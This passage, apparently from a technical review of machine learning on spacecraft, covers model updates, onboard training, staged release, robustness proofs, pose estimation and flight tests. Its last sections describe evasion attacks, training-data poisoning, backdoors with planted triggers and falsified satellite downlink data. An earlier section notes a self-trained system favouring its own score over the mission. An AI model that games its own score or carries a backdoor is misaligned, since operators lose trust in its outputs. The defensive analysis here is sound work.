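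| Network | Upload at 32 bits | Upload at 8 bits | Accuracy of four training runs at 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, two convolutional layers | 4 hours | 1 hour | 94.2–94.9% |
| Reduced, one convolutional layer | 13 minutes | 4 minutes | 93.8–94.7% |
| Single linear layer | 3 minutes | 1 minute | 90.2–95.0% |

Storing the parameters in fewer bits changed the accuracy by less than 0.6 percentage points. Choosing a simpler network saved much more time than compressing the original one, though two of the four single-layer runs reached only about 90 percent accuracy. The reported accuracies may be somewhat too high, because Ekelund and colleagues used the test data to decide when to stop training and scientists on the ground had already cleaned the measurements. The smallest networks could have more difficulty with raw data on the spacecraft.

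The logistics company D-Orbit's satellite, launched on 30 June 2021, shows what a complete update involves. It carried WorldFloods, a set of models that mark water, land and cloud in pictures. The team had trained them on calibrated 10-metre-resolution images from ESA's Sentinel-2 satellites, but the webcam-like camera on board had a resolution of about one kilometre. *In-orbit demonstration of a re-trainable machine learning payload for processing optical imagery* (Mateo-Garcia, Veitch-Michaelis et al., 2023) reports that the model tried on the camera's pictures produced mostly random noise. Matching the colours of the two cameras didn't help, and neither did retraining on Sentinel-2 images reduced to the coarser resolution.

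The team then downloaded four pictures from the satellite, marked water, land and cloud by hand, and cut the pictures into 5,048 overlapping tiles for training. They trained on three pictures and tested on the fourth, in all four combinations. Accuracy became comparable to that of the original models on Sentinel-2 images. The mission limited uploaded packets to 500 kilobytes, so Mateo-Garcia and colleagues chose a small network with about 260,000 parameters. After the upload, the network outlined water in a new picture on board, with some false detections in a corner where the lens darkened the image. Retraining made a useless model work, though four pictures from one camera are too few to establish an error rate.

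Software that surrounds the model can take longer to send than the model. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the Chinese satellite BUPT-2, which has four to six ten-minute contacts with the ground each day. At 200 kilobits per second, a typical container for a vision program (the program packaged with everything it needs to run) would take about 10.7 hours to send, or roughly two weeks of contacts. The paper's system, SateLight, compares the old and new versions on the ground, sends only the differences and rebuilds the program on board. In tests with ten applications, it cut transmission time by 57 percent on average compared with the best alternative, and the team performed a live update in orbit.

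Li and colleagues suggest sending model parameters in the same way, but have not shown that this works. Retraining usually changes almost every parameter slightly, so there may be few unchanged blocks to leave out unless the team keeps most of the model fixed.

### Updating only part of a model

Engineers can freeze a model's early layers, which detect general features such as edges and textures, and retrain only the last layer. If the last layer turns 256 features into scores for "cloudy" and "clear", it has 514 parameters: 512 weights and two constants. At 32 bits each, uploading them to the satellite takes about a quarter of a second at 64 kilobits per second. Retraining the last layer works only if the frozen layers still extract useful information. If a damaged lens blurs every edge, new weights in the last layer cannot restore the detail.

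A low-rank update allows changes deeper in the network. Instead of replacing a table of weights $W$, engineers add the product of two narrow tables:

$$W_{\text{new}}=W+BA$$

If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million weights. If $B$ has four columns and $A$ has four rows, together they contain only 8,000. Sending $A$ and $B$ takes 4 seconds instead of 500, but using them restricts the kinds of change that training can make.

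Operators can sometimes adjust the program that uses a network's output without changing the network itself. In the magnetosphere study, a short program smooths the network's labels over time and decides when the spacecraft has entered a region worth recording at a high rate. Three settings determine how quickly it reacts, and a fourth lists the regions of interest. Scientists can change that list to target a different region, provided the network already recognises it.

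### Learning on board

Onboard learning avoids sending the parameters. Its appeal grows with distance and mission length, and *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Space Robot Operations* (2026) argues that robots on long missions will have to update their abilities with data they collect during the mission. In 2024 ECSS recommended against onboard retraining for all but rather simple models, citing the computing environment that training requires and the data that the ground would need to check the result. It also warned of a feedback loop in which the system favours actions that improve its own score over those that serve the mission. For example, a camera that selected its own training pictures might select easy scenes over open ocean.

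Experiments in orbit have since gone beyond the expectations in the handbook. The most detailed account concerns Edge Node Lite, a small-satellite payload with a thermal camera and a commercial Nvidia graphics processor. In *Learning in Orbit*, Lupu, Grauer and colleagues (2026) describe using the payload to train a network to mark the Moon in thermal pictures. The network had already learned general visual features on the ground from some 14 million images. The team labelled 40 of the satellite's pictures by hand and sent up the labels. On 8 August 2025, the satellite trained the network on its labelled pictures, going through them 60 times in about 13 minutes.

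The resulting network scored above 0.9 on mean intersection over union, where a perfect prediction scores 1. The score for one class, such as "Moon", is the area where the prediction and the correct answer overlap, divided by the area that either of them covers. The mean is taken over all classes. The team held back only eight pictures for testing, 20 percent of the total, and a warm Moon against a cold sky is a fairly simple target, although streaks and overexposure complicated it.

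The labels took up 172 kilobytes, compared with 6.5 megabytes for the network's parameters. At 64 kilobits per second, the labels would take 22 seconds to send and the parameters nearly 14 minutes. The satellite did not adapt by itself, because people on the ground still had to receive the pictures and label them. This arrangement also let people choose the training data, which reduces the risk of the feedback loop.

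Power and heat can both cut training short on a satellite. On a ground copy of the payload, the computer lost power after about 30 seconds of training because short spikes in current exceeded what the satellite's power system could supply. The problem had not appeared in an earlier test, although that test used more power on average. The engineers switched the processor from its 20-watt to its 15-watt mode. On BUPT-1, a sister satellite of BUPT-2, one AI processor could run at full load for about nine hours before the structure reached its temperature limit of 30 °C. With two running together, the structure reached that limit in about 40 minutes.

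Lupu and colleagues describe their training run as the first on a graphics processor aboard a free-flying spacecraft. They credit ESA's OPS-SAT, launched in 2019, with the first retraining of an onboard model on live flight data. Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues (2023), in *Fast model inference and training on-board of Satellites*, also believed they were the first to train a model on board. Their software, running on another D-Orbit satellite, took 0.11 seconds to condense each tile of 4.8 by 4.8 kilometres into a short numerical description. It then trained the model on a few of these descriptions instead of the full images. These projects show that small training jobs are feasible in orbit.

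Retraining isn't always the right correction. The Edge Node team used its Moon detector to steer the satellite, and in early runs the satellite swung past the Moon and back. The engineers halved the control gain, which sets how strongly the satellite reacts to an error, and turned off a smoothing filter that delayed its response. Between 10 and 26 January 2026, the average pointing error over the first three minutes fell from 177 pixels to 7, with no change to the network's parameters. If the engineers had attributed the error to the network, they could have spent weeks collecting new pictures to retrain it.

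### Learning across a constellation

Satellites of the same type could learn from one another's experience. In federated learning, as Wang (2026), in *On-Orbit Space AI*, describes it, each satellite trains on its own data and shares only information about the model, such as its new parameters. A ground station or one of the satellites combines these and sends the result back, or neighbouring satellites combine them directly. The usual method is an average weighted by the amount of data:

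$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{n}\,\theta_k$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the set of parameters from satellite $k$, $n_k is$ its number of training examples, and $n$ is the total across all satellites. Suppose one satellite has 300 examples and learns a value of 0.2 for some parameter, while another has 100 examples and learns 0.6. The weighted average is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3.

The method saves bandwidth only when the models are much smaller than the data. If a satellite sends and receives one million 8-bit parameters in each of 50 rounds at 64 kilobits per second, it needs 12,500 seconds of radio contact, the same as for uploading the 25-million-parameter model once. Four labelled pictures would need less contact time, if they were enough. Fast links between satellites shorten the transfers, but each satellite still needs labels for its own data.

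Wang lists further obstacles. Satellites are often out of contact, so some contribute parameters from an older round. They also observe different places, so averaging a model trained only on ocean with one trained only on ice may produce a model that works poorly on both. Radiation can corrupt one satellite's contribution, and an attacker who controls a satellite could poison the shared model.

The available experiments took place on the ground. In simulations for *PAseos Simulates the Environment for Operating multiple Spacecraft* (2023), the timing of radio contacts and passages through Earth's shadow directly affected the trained model's accuracy. *Rapid Distributed Fine-tuning of a Segmentation Model Onboard Satellites* (2024) used a real satellite processor but simulated the orbits, power and temperature. Central retraining is easier to check for missions with good ground contact, and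 federated learning is justified mainly for constellations that have too much data to send down.

### Releasing an update safely

A retrained model may work worse than the old one or stop the system altogether, so ECSS advises against replacing a model all at once. Besides keeping earlier versions, it recommends a secure upload and release methods borrowed from ordinary software. Combined with common security practice, this gives the following sequence:

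1. **Version.** The team gives the new model a number and records its training data, settings, compression and expected inputs. A model trained for one exposure setting can fail if the camera software still uses another, so the record also lists the compatible software.
2. **Validate.** The team compresses the model as it will fly, runs it on a copy of the flight computer, and compares it with the old model on both old and new test data. The old data show whether better results over snow have come at the expense of desert. The team also checks the safety cage and recalibrates any monitor that depends on the model.
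3. **Sign.** Software calculates a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key on the ground. The spacecraft checks the signature with a matching public key, so it can reject a file that somebody altered or forged. A signature cannot show that the model is good, because the team could sign a faulty or poisoned model by mistake.
4. **Run in shadow mode.** The new model processes live data but controls nothing. Operators compare its outputs with those of the old model, which remains in charge.
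5. **Release in stages.** The new model handles a small share of the work, perhaps one orbit in twenty or one satellite in a constellation, and the share grows if the results are good. Another method keeps both models active and sends each type of input to the one that handles it better.
6. **Keep a way back.** The old model stays in protected memory, and simple software restores it if the new one crashes, breaks a limit or receives no confirmation from the ground in time.

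Shadow mode works well for a cloud filter because the pictures are the same whichever model processes them. It works less well for an attitude controller. The old controller is still steering, so the new one is tested only in situations the old one creates, and operators can't see how the new one's small errors would build up. Engineers can partly make up for this by testing the new controller in a simulator and then letting it steer for short, supervised periods, much as the InnoCube team limited its experiments to 15 minutes. Shadow mode also needs enough memory and power for two models, which a very small satellite may not have.

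The Edge Node satellite has a simple way to recover from faulty flight software. Its main computer starts from a read-only "golden image" at every power reset. Operators can upload a second version, but if it fails, the computer returns to the golden image at the next start. A separate timer resets the computer if the lowest-priority task hasn't run for 10 seconds, which catches a frozen program. A small microcontroller can restore the payload computer from a stored launch snapshot, even if that computer no longer works.

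SateLight on BUPT-2 can also undo a failed update without waiting for the next ground contact. Recovery takes about 36 seconds, which is harmless for a cloud filter. But a satellite turning at one degree per second would rotate 36 degrees in that time, so an attitude controller needs a fallback that is already running.

Restoring an old version of a model cannot reverse changes to a sensor, recover a deleted picture or replace spent fuel. If the team sent the update because the camera had degraded, the old model will still be unsuitable, and operators may do better to switch the function off while they prepare another version.

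### Why continuous learning is hard to verify

The release process assumes a finished version to test. A model that keeps learning in orbit changes its parameters after each batch of data, so the model in use is no longer the one tested before launch. New training can also erase what the model learned earlier, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. A filter that trains for six months on data from polar ice may become worse at processing data from deserts, and nobody will notice until it processes desert data again.

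One remedy is to restrict how far the model can move from the version that engineers tested. For a simple last layer this gives an exact guarantee. Suppose the frozen part of the network produces a list of features $x$, and the score is the weighted sum $w\cdot x$. If learning changes the weights by $\Delta w$, the change in the score satisfies

$$\lvert\Delta w\cdot x\rvert\le\lVert\Delta w\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert$$

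where the double bars denote length, the square root of the sum of squares. If the software scales every feature list to length 1 and keeps the total change in the weights below 0.2, no score can move by 0.2 or more. With a dividing line at 0.5, a picture that scored 0.8 before the learning began is certain to keep its label, but one that scored 0.6 may lose it. The software has to measure the change from the tested version. If it allowed 0.2 per update instead, ten updates could add up to 2. For changes throughout a deep network, comparable guarantees are much harder to calculate and often too loose to be useful.

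A limit on the weights also limits how much drift the model can adapt to. The ECSS handbook instead suggests considering what kind of safety cage would let training continue while keeping performance within a safe range. The cage could include a running evaluation, and should preferably use conventional software, since a second learning model could add its own failures. The handbook also proposes penalising outputs near the cage's limits during training. This makes unsafe outputs less likely but doesn't rule them out, so the cage must still check every output.

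Wang prefers controlled updates to unrestricted learning in orbit, with an audit trail, gradual release and the ability to restore an earlier version. A spacecraft could follow this by training a candidate copy while the tested model remains in use. At fixed intervals, it would test the copy on a small stored set of pictures that includes snow, desert and known difficult cases, and send the scores to the ground for approval. Each approved copy then becomes a fixed version that operators can identify and restore. Waiting for approval delays an update by at least one ground contact, which is acceptable for most imaging satellites. A probe that has to adapt to a failed thruster within minutes may not be able to wait. In that case, a tested conventional controller is a safer fallback than a model just retrained on board.

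## Robustness to unfamiliar inputs

Even a quick correction has to wait for a ground contact, and one that needs new pictures and labels can take weeks. Until then, the onboard model has to work with whatever data its sensors produce. Without air to scatter sunlight in orbit, the lit side of a satellite can be overexposed while the shaded side is black in the same picture. Stray light entering the lens from outside the camera's view can leave a bright patch that resembles part of the target. A lander or helicopter can reach terrain unlike any in its test images. Such inputs can lead a model to a wrong answer even though nobody has tampered with them.

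### Noise, saturation and missing values

Random sensor noise does fairly little harm because errors in opposite directions partly cancel over many readings, but a constant offset doesn't cancel. Saturation can be worse, because a saturated sensor returns its maximum value however large the true value is. Suppose a gyroscope can measure up to 100 degrees per second, and the spacecraft turns at 150 degrees per second for one second. Software that adds up the rotation records a turn of 100 degrees instead of 150. The gyroscope works normally a moment later, but the calculated attitude stays 50 degrees off until a different sensor corrects it. A model that receives this attitude will output a command that suits the calculated attitude, not the spacecraft's true one.

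When a value is missing, the software must put something in its place. If it substitutes zero for a missing battery temperature, the model receives what looks like a reading from a freezing battery. Repeating the last valid reading avoids this but hides any change since then. It is safer to give the model an extra input that marks the value as missing, and to include missing values in the training data.

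A working sensor can also deliver too little information, as the Ingenuity helicopter's camera probably did in 2024 over ground with little texture. Ingenuity's navigation software was conventional rather than machine-learned, but a trained model that estimated speed from the same pictures would face the same problem, because training can't recover detail that the pictures don't contain.

### Local robustness

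The requirement that similar inputs should produce equivalent outputs has a precise form. Let $f$ be the model, $x$ an input and $\delta$ a disturbance added to it. The model is locally robust at $x$ if

$$f(x+\delta)\in S\quad\text{for every }\delta\text{ with }\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

$S$ is the set of outputs that the engineers allow, and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the largest disturbance they consider. For a cloud filter, $S$ might contain only the label "cloudy". For an attitude controller, it might contain every torque within 5 percent of the undisturbed command. The double bars denote the size of the disturbance. In the following example, that size is the largest change to any single number in the input.

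Take a simple filter that describes each picture by its brightness, sharpness and whiteness, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score}=2\times\text{brightness}-1.5\times\text{sharpness}+0.5\times\text{whiteness}$$

The filter labels a picture "cloudy" if the score is above 1. A picture with brightness 0.8, sharpness 0.3 and whiteness 0.4 scores 1.35. If each value can be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$, the score can change by at most $(2+1.5+0.5)\,\varepsilon=4\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the score stays at 1.15 or higher, so the label cannot change. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the score could fall to 0.95, and the filter would label the picture "clear". The label is safe as long as $\varepsilon$ is below $0.35/4=0.0875$.

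In the worst case, the brightness and whiteness are too low and the sharpness is too high, all by the full amount. Random noise rarely causes this, but an attacker could do it deliberately. The result applies only to this picture, and one that scored 1.02 would have almost no margin. A robust label can also be wrong, such as when a filter labels a snowfield "cloudy" with a comfortable margin.

The definition suits sensor noise better than harsh light. A moving shadow can change a pixel from 0.9 to 0.1, and an $\varepsilon$ large enough to allow that change would also allow images with completely different content. For changes in lighting, a better test is to vary a few physical quantities, such as the Sun's angle and the exposure time, and check the output across the whole range.

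### What formal verification can bound

Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a given range. The calculation for the linear filter is a very small example. Neural networks are harder to verify because their units are not linear. One common type of unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, so it has two possible states. An exact proof has to account for every combination of states that the disturbed input could produce.

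InnoCube's network has 192 units in its hidden layers. If each could be in one of two states, there could be up to $2^{192}$ combinations, or about $6\times10^{57}$. A small disturbance leaves most units in the same state, so exact proofs are feasible for small networks and small values of $\varepsilon$. With a larger disturbance, or an image model with millions of parameters, too many combinations remain for an exact proof.

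Faster methods, some of which ECSS lists among its references, calculate a range of possible values for each unit and carry these ranges through the network. They can overestimate the effect of a disturbance. For example, if two units carry the same brightness, between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0, but treating the two ranges separately gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such overestimates can grow from layer to layer, so the method may fail to prove that a safe network is safe, although any proof it does produce is valid.

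Control makes the problem harder because each command changes the satellite's state and therefore the next input. If the calculated range of attitudes grows by 5 percent at each step, it widens from 0.1 degrees to 13 degrees after 100 steps. InnoCube's controller issues a command every second, so 100 steps take less than two minutes. In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) consider formal verification impractical for complex spacecraft control because it only works for small state spaces and short periods.

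Djebko and colleagues nevertheless want more research on formal verification to complement InnoCube's safety cage. Engineers should first check whether they need a proof about the network. If the only requirement is that a torque stays below a limit, a line of conventional code that caps it is enough, and the InnoCube team limited its wheels this way.

### Estimating a satellite's pose from pictures

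To dock with a damaged satellite, a spacecraft needs the satellite's pose, meaning its relative position and orientation. A neural network can estimate pose from camera images, but there are few pictures from orbit to train on, so teams use rendered images. Renderings differ from photographs in many small ways. For example, a network may learn that the edges of a solar panel are always sharp, then lose accuracy on photographs in which glare blurs them. *Domain Generalization for In-Orbit 6D Pose Estimation* (2024) identifies lighting and the texture of the spacecraft's surface as the main differences between the renderings and photographs in SPEED+, the standard data set for this task.

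SPEED+ contains about 60,000 rendered images of the Tango satellite and 9,531 photographs of a physical model of it in a laboratory at Stanford University. *Bridging the Domain Gap in Satellite Pose Estimation* (2022) describes the photographs as 6,740 "lightbox" pictures taken in soft light, similar to sunlight reflected from Earth, and 2,791 "sunlamp" pictures taken under an arc lamp that imitates direct sunlight. The laboratory's calibration limits the precision of rotation error measurements to about 0.17 degrees.

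The lowest errors so far come from Church and Nikolian (2026), in *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation*. Their network locates known points on the satellite, and a geometric calculation then finds the pose that would put those points there. They started from DINOv3, a large image model from Meta, and trained small additions to it on rendered images only. They compare their results with earlier ones, including those of TangoUnchained and lava1302, which won the two parts of a competition in 2021–22, the later method EagerNet, and a 2026 study by Bergia and colleagues that also used DINOv3:

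| Method | Laboratory photographs in training | Mean rotation error, lightbox | Mean rotation error, sunlamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| TangoUnchained (2022) | Yes | 3.19° | 4.30° |
| lava1302 (2022) | Yes | 6.66° | 2.73° |
| EagerNet (2023) | No | 1.75° | 2.66° |
| Bergia and colleagues (2026) | No | 3.27° | 4.06° |
| Bergia and colleagues (2026), after further training | Yes, without labels | 2.57° | 3.25° |
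| Church and Nikolian (2026) | No | 1.17° | 1.56° |

The lava1302 team did best under the lamp but had more than twice TangoUnchained's error in soft light, so good results in one type of lighting do not guarantee good results in another. The comparison isn't entirely even because Church and Nikolian cropped each picture around the satellite's known position, whereas the competition teams and EagerNet had to find the satellite first.

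Measuring the gap between simulation and reality directly would require comparing the same network's errors on rendered images and on photographs. Church and Nikolian report errors only for the photographs. Bergia and colleagues provide indirect evidence. Further training on unlabelled photographs cut their errors by about a fifth, which suggests that the mismatch between renderings and photographs had caused at least that much of the error. A real mission could do similar training on arrival. *Robust Multi-Task Learning and Online Refinement for Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2022) used the photographs only for refinement after the main training, because pictures of the real target become available only once operations begin.

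The design of the network matters as well as its training data. *Precision-Aware Illumination-Disentangled Vision Transformer for Spacecraft 6D Pose Estimation* (2026) presents a network intended to separate the effects of lighting, which calculates the pose directly from the picture without first locating known points. According to Church and Nikolian, this network and other recent ones that predict the pose directly have mean errors above 11 degrees on the laboratory photographs.

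A mean error of 1.56 degrees shifts a point one metre from the satellite's centre by 2.7 centimetres, which may be acceptable. But the best version was wrong by more than 30 degrees on 13 of the 9,531 photographs, often because they were nearly black or full of glare. In many such cases, the network had mistaken the almost symmetrical satellite for its mirror image. With a smaller network, fewer than one lightbox picture in 200 had an error this large, yet these pictures accounted for about a fifth of the mean error. Checking whether the calculated distance was plausible would have caught only one of these reversals in each kind of light.

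Thirteen failures amount to about one picture in 730. In an actual approach they would probably come in clusters, because the same bad light can last for many frames. The rate may also be too low, because SPEED+ excludes pictures with severe overexposure, according to *Event-RGB Fusion for Spacecraft Pose Estimation Under Harsh Lighting* (2025). None of these error rates comes from pictures taken in orbit.

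The accuracy also requires a lot of computing. The network has 840 million parameters, and one pass takes 134 milliseconds on a small Nvidia computer that draws 32 watts, or 420 milliseconds at 11 watts. The best result combines three such networks, each applied to four rotated copies of the picture. These twelve passes take about 1.6 seconds at 32 watts and 5 seconds at 11 watts. A single pass has somewhat larger errors of 1.34 and 1.84 degrees, but it looks like the better choice for most missions.

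### Varied simulation and added noise

If engineers cannot make a simulator match reality exactly, they can vary its settings so widely that reality is likely to fall within the range, a method called domain randomisation. The InnoCube team varied the simulated satellite's moments of inertia, which determine how hard it is to turn, by up to 15 percent on each axis. It also allowed for an error of up to 25 percent in the compensation for the satellite's magnetism. The team later had to use only one of the two planned sets of magnetic coils, and the range was wide enough to cover the shortfall.

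Another example comes from the US Naval Research Laboratory. Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, trained neural networks to fly Astrobee, a 30-centimetre cube that moves around inside the International Space Station with electric fans. One network practised moves of full difficulty from the beginning. Two others followed a curriculum of 22 levels, in which the simulator gradually increased the variation in the position and orientation of the goal and in the robot's mass, normally 9.1 kilograms. In simulated tests, a move was successful if the robot ended within 10 centimetres and 20 degrees of its goal:

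| Training | Success at normal mass | Success with mass varied by up to 9 kg |
|---|---|---|
| No curriculum | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Curriculum, mass varied by up to 1.5 kg | 92.0% | 89.2% |
| Curriculum, mass varied by up to 9 kg | 95.4% | 92.1% |

The curriculum made by far the largest difference, but mainly because the network trained without it never learned the task properly, even at normal mass. Training with the widest variation in mass added about three percentage points. The gain was just as large at normal mass, so it is weak evidence that the variation made the network more robust to changes in mass.

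The team flew only the network trained with the smaller variation. On the station, it completed manoeuvres such as undocking, rotating and redocking. The robot stopped short of its half-metre undocking target, but within the permitted error. The experiment shows that a controller trained in simulation can work on a space station, but not that it is better than Astrobee's standard controller, which handled altered mass about as well in a NASA simulation.

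Training in varied simulations takes a lot of computing. InnoCube's final round of training alone used a billion simulated steps. In principle, too much variation can also reduce performance, because a single set of parameters has to suit both a light robot and a heavy one. Astrobee's network showed no such loss.

Image models need varied training pictures. *CAD-Free Learning of Spacecraft Pose Estimators via NeRF-Based Augmentations* (2026) creates this variety with a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that learns a three-dimensional scene from pictures and can render it from new viewpoints. The researchers train a pose estimator on pictures with one kind of lighting and test it on pictures with other kinds, which is a harder test than holding back random pictures from the same set.

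Adding noise to the training inputs makes a model less dependent on exact readings. To obtain realistic noise, the InnoCube team cooled a ground copy of the satellite in a vacuum chamber, switched off the pumps and cooling, and recorded the sensors while it warmed up. The simulator then added a random offset, held constant during each manoeuvre, and fresh noise at each time step, both typically 20 percent larger than measured. Adding the noise takes little effort once the measurements exist, but it covers only the kinds of error that were measured.

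### Extra sensors and tests by condition

Some inputs are so poor that no training will help, and the spacecraft needs a different sensor. One example is an event camera, whose pixels record changes in brightness instead of complete pictures. Combining it with an ordinary camera helps in strong glare, because the event camera can still capture a satellite's structure when the ordinary picture is overexposed.

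Combining sensors, which engineers call sensor fusion, works best when the sensors fail under different conditions. The way the software combines their readings also matters. If three thermometers read 20, 21 and 95 degrees, the average is a misleading 45, whereas the middle value is 21. Extra sensors also add mass and use power. Church and Nikolian describe a laser distance sensor for docking that draws about 71 watts and weighs 12 to 15 kilograms, while the entire InnoCube satellite weighs 4.2 kilograms.

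Whichever methods a team uses, it should test the system separately under different conditions, because an average can hide failures. The cloud filter had a good average but did poorly on snow, and a pose estimator with a low overall error can still fail when the Sun is low over the bright Earth. Engineers can divide the operational design domain into slices and set a minimum score for each.

Combining twelve Sun angles, ten exposure levels, two backgrounds and five distances gives 1,200 slices. If a model makes no errors in 300 independent tests of one slice, engineers can be about 95 percent confident that its error rate there is below 1 percent. Testing every slice to this level would take 360,000 images, nearly 38 times the number of laboratory photographs in SPEED+. A team can render that many images but cannot realistically photograph them, so it makes sense to save photographs for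 the slices that look most dangerous.

Software can help find those slices. Hobbs and colleagues used adaptive stress testing, in which a program searches for conditions that make a controller fail, and also tested many combinations of conditions. Such a search runs the controller many times, so it needs a fast simulator, and it finds only the failures that the simulator can reproduce.

### Neural controllers in orbit

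InnoCube's first flight test, on 30 October 2025, used an early version of the network. The operators had tightened the safety limits since its training, leaving it with about 15 percent of the wheel torque it had in training. The network still turned the satellite to within 1 degree of its target on each axis in 114 seconds and held it there for 276 seconds.

In December the team tested a version retrained for the new limits. On 17 December the satellite used it to make the same turn six times in a row. In orbit, the satellite took 44 to 96 seconds to settle, compared with 36 to 38 seconds in simulation. Its pointing after settling was about as accurate as in simulation, with errors below 1 degree on each axis. The safety cage did not have to intervene in any of the experiments.

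The reaction wheels behaved in ways the simulator did not model. A wheel could fail to respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after being switched on, and it could also stop responding near zero speed. On one occasion, the measured speed jumped by about 185 revolutions per minute although the satellite's motion did not change. On 8 December, an unresponsive wheel delayed a turn, but the controller completed it once the wheel recovered. Djebko and colleagues left these faults out of later training to test whether the network could handle them without training on them.

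The pointing figures come from the satellite's own gyroscopes, without a star tracker or other external reference. A remaining gyroscope offset of 0.01 degrees per second would let the satellite drift by 2.8 degrees over 276 seconds while its telemetry still showed it on target. The flights therefore show good control relative to the measured attitude, but don't establish how accurately the satellite actually pointed.

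InnoCube's conventional controller settled to within 1 degree in only five of the 13 manoeuvres in two comparable experiments. The engineers had designed it for much looser requirements, with permitted errors of 17 degrees or more, and hadn't tuned it for high performance, so this result doesn't prove that the neural network is the better approach.

In July 2026 the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) announced that a neural network had controlled the orientation of a CubeSat, a small satellite built from standard units, within a single orbit and without human intervention (AFRL, 2026). The announcement gives no pointing errors. Hobbs and colleagues, whose team includes an AFRL researcher, provide measurements from what is probably the same flight. Their network chose where the satellite should point, and the satellite's existing control system turned it there, whereas InnoCube's network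 commanded the wheels directly.

The CubeSat had to keep its sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. It met both requirements until about 1,250 seconds into the test. As the Sun approached the target direction, the network turned the sensor away, which broke the pointing requirement but still avoided the Sun. If the Sun is less than 15 degrees from the target direction, no orientation can satisfy both requirements, and turning away is the right choice. If the Sun was farther than that from the target direction when the sensor left the 30-degree range, the network turned the sensor away too early.

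Before the flight, the team ran thousands of tests in a simple simulation, ten with the spacecraft's processor connected to a more detailed simulator, and eight that also included attitude-control hardware. In the processor tests, the team found an error in the calculation of the pointing commands and saw that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between them. The team might have missed these problems if it had only checked the network's answers to recorded inputs, because the settling delay becomes visible only when each command affects the next input.

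The simulations matched the flight well. Simulated and actual attitude typically differed by less than 5 degrees, and the difference was largest while the satellite settled after big turns. But the team ran these simulations after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions, so the match is stronger evidence that the simulator is accurate than that it can predict a flight in advance. Hobbs and colleagues recommend using ground tests to find trends and likely limits.

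A monitoring program also rated the flight conditions as similar to those in the simulations, so the flight provides little evidence about unfamiliar inputs. InnoCube's unexpected wheel faults were a harder test. Teams could gather more such evidence on the ground by adding sensor and wheel faults to their hardware tests, which Hobbs and colleagues suggest but have not yet done.

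## Robustness to manipulated inputs and training data

A deliberate change to an input can affect a model's output more than random noise of the same size, and the gap widens as the input gets larger. Suppose a filter computes a score by adding up 10,000 pixels, each multiplied by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. If noise changes every pixel by 0.01 at random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by $0.01\times0.01\times\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.01$. If an attacker instead matches the sign of each change to the pixel's weight, nothing cancels and the score moves by $0.01\times0.01\times10{,}000=1$, a hundred times as far, although the two pictures look equally noisy. Neural networks aren't linear, but they often behave similarly for small changes, so a model that tolerates sensor noise can still fail against a deliberate change of the same size.

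An evasion attack alters an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output, but leaves the model unchanged. Poisoning corrupts the training data or a model update so that the resulting model misbehaves. If poisoning only makes the model less accurate, ordinary tests can catch it. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, a pattern that the attacker planted during training. A cloud filter with a backdoor could sort every test picture correctly but wrongly discard pictures that contain a certain shape on the ground.

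An attacker's choice among these depends on what they can access. Fooling the model is almost the only option for someone who can only paint a roof, but someone who can send commands to the satellite can switch off its camera instead.

### The scene and the sensors

An attacker can manipulate a spacecraft's camera input with access only to an object that the spacecraft will photograph. Weber and Franke (2024), in *Space-Domain AI Applications need Rigorous Security Risk Analysis*, cite a pattern printed on clothes that hid the wearer from person-detection software. Thummala, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft*, give the example of a Falcon 9 rocket landing on a ship at sea. If its guidance relied on a camera, an attacker could alter the markings on the deck to mislead it.

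The size needed for a physical pattern to deceive a model that analyses satellite images is a serious obstacle for an attacker. If the pattern has to be 20 pixels wide to affect the model, it must measure 10 metres across for a camera with half-metre pixels and 200 metres for Sentinel-2's 10-metre pixels. It also has to work in haze, at different Sun angles and from different viewing directions. Hiding an object under a tarpaulin takes much less effort, and because orbits are predictable, a ship's crew can often wait until the satellite has passed. A deceptive pattern is therefore useful mainly when the object has to stay in plain view, or when the attacker wants the model to detect something that isn't there.

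An attack on a sensor requires a signal that the sensor can detect. Weber and Franke mention ultrasound that disturbed the gyroscopes of drones, but this method wouldn't work against a satellite in orbit because sound doesn't travel through a vacuum. Satellite-navigation signals are a more realistic target because they are weak and, for civilian users, unencrypted. A false position could mislead any onboard model that uses it.

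Jamming, which drowns the real signal in noise, takes less skill than faking a convincing signal and is enough for an attacker who only wants to stop the satellite from collecting data. Waterman (2023), in *How Earth Observation Companies Stay Ahead of the Cyber Threat*, reports radio interference with low-orbit satellites over conflict zones, which affected Capella Space's navigation signals and imaging data. These reports don't indicate that anyone was trying to fool a model. Because jamming is usually obvious, faking a signal makes sense only if the attack must go unnoticed.

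### The radio link

An attacker can falsify the data a satellite sends down by transmitting a stronger signal near the ground station, if the station cannot verify where the data came from. *Firefly* (Salkield, Köhler and colleagues, 2023) studies this threat to NASA's fire-mapping service, which sends alerts to users in more than 160 countries. The service relies partly on the Terra and Aqua satellites, whose downlink is unencrypted so that scientists everywhere can receive it.

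The researchers set up the same decoding software that NASA's processing centre uses. They took archived readings of California during fires in 2015, altered two infrared channels and ran the result through the software. They were able to add false fires and remove real ones. Adding a fire was harder, because the software checks that each hotspot stands out from its surroundings, isn't in water and fits the visible image. Removing a fire only required smoothing out the infrared peaks, which an attacker could do in real time. Badly formed data also crashed the software, so an attacker who only wanted to interrupt the service would not need realistic fires.

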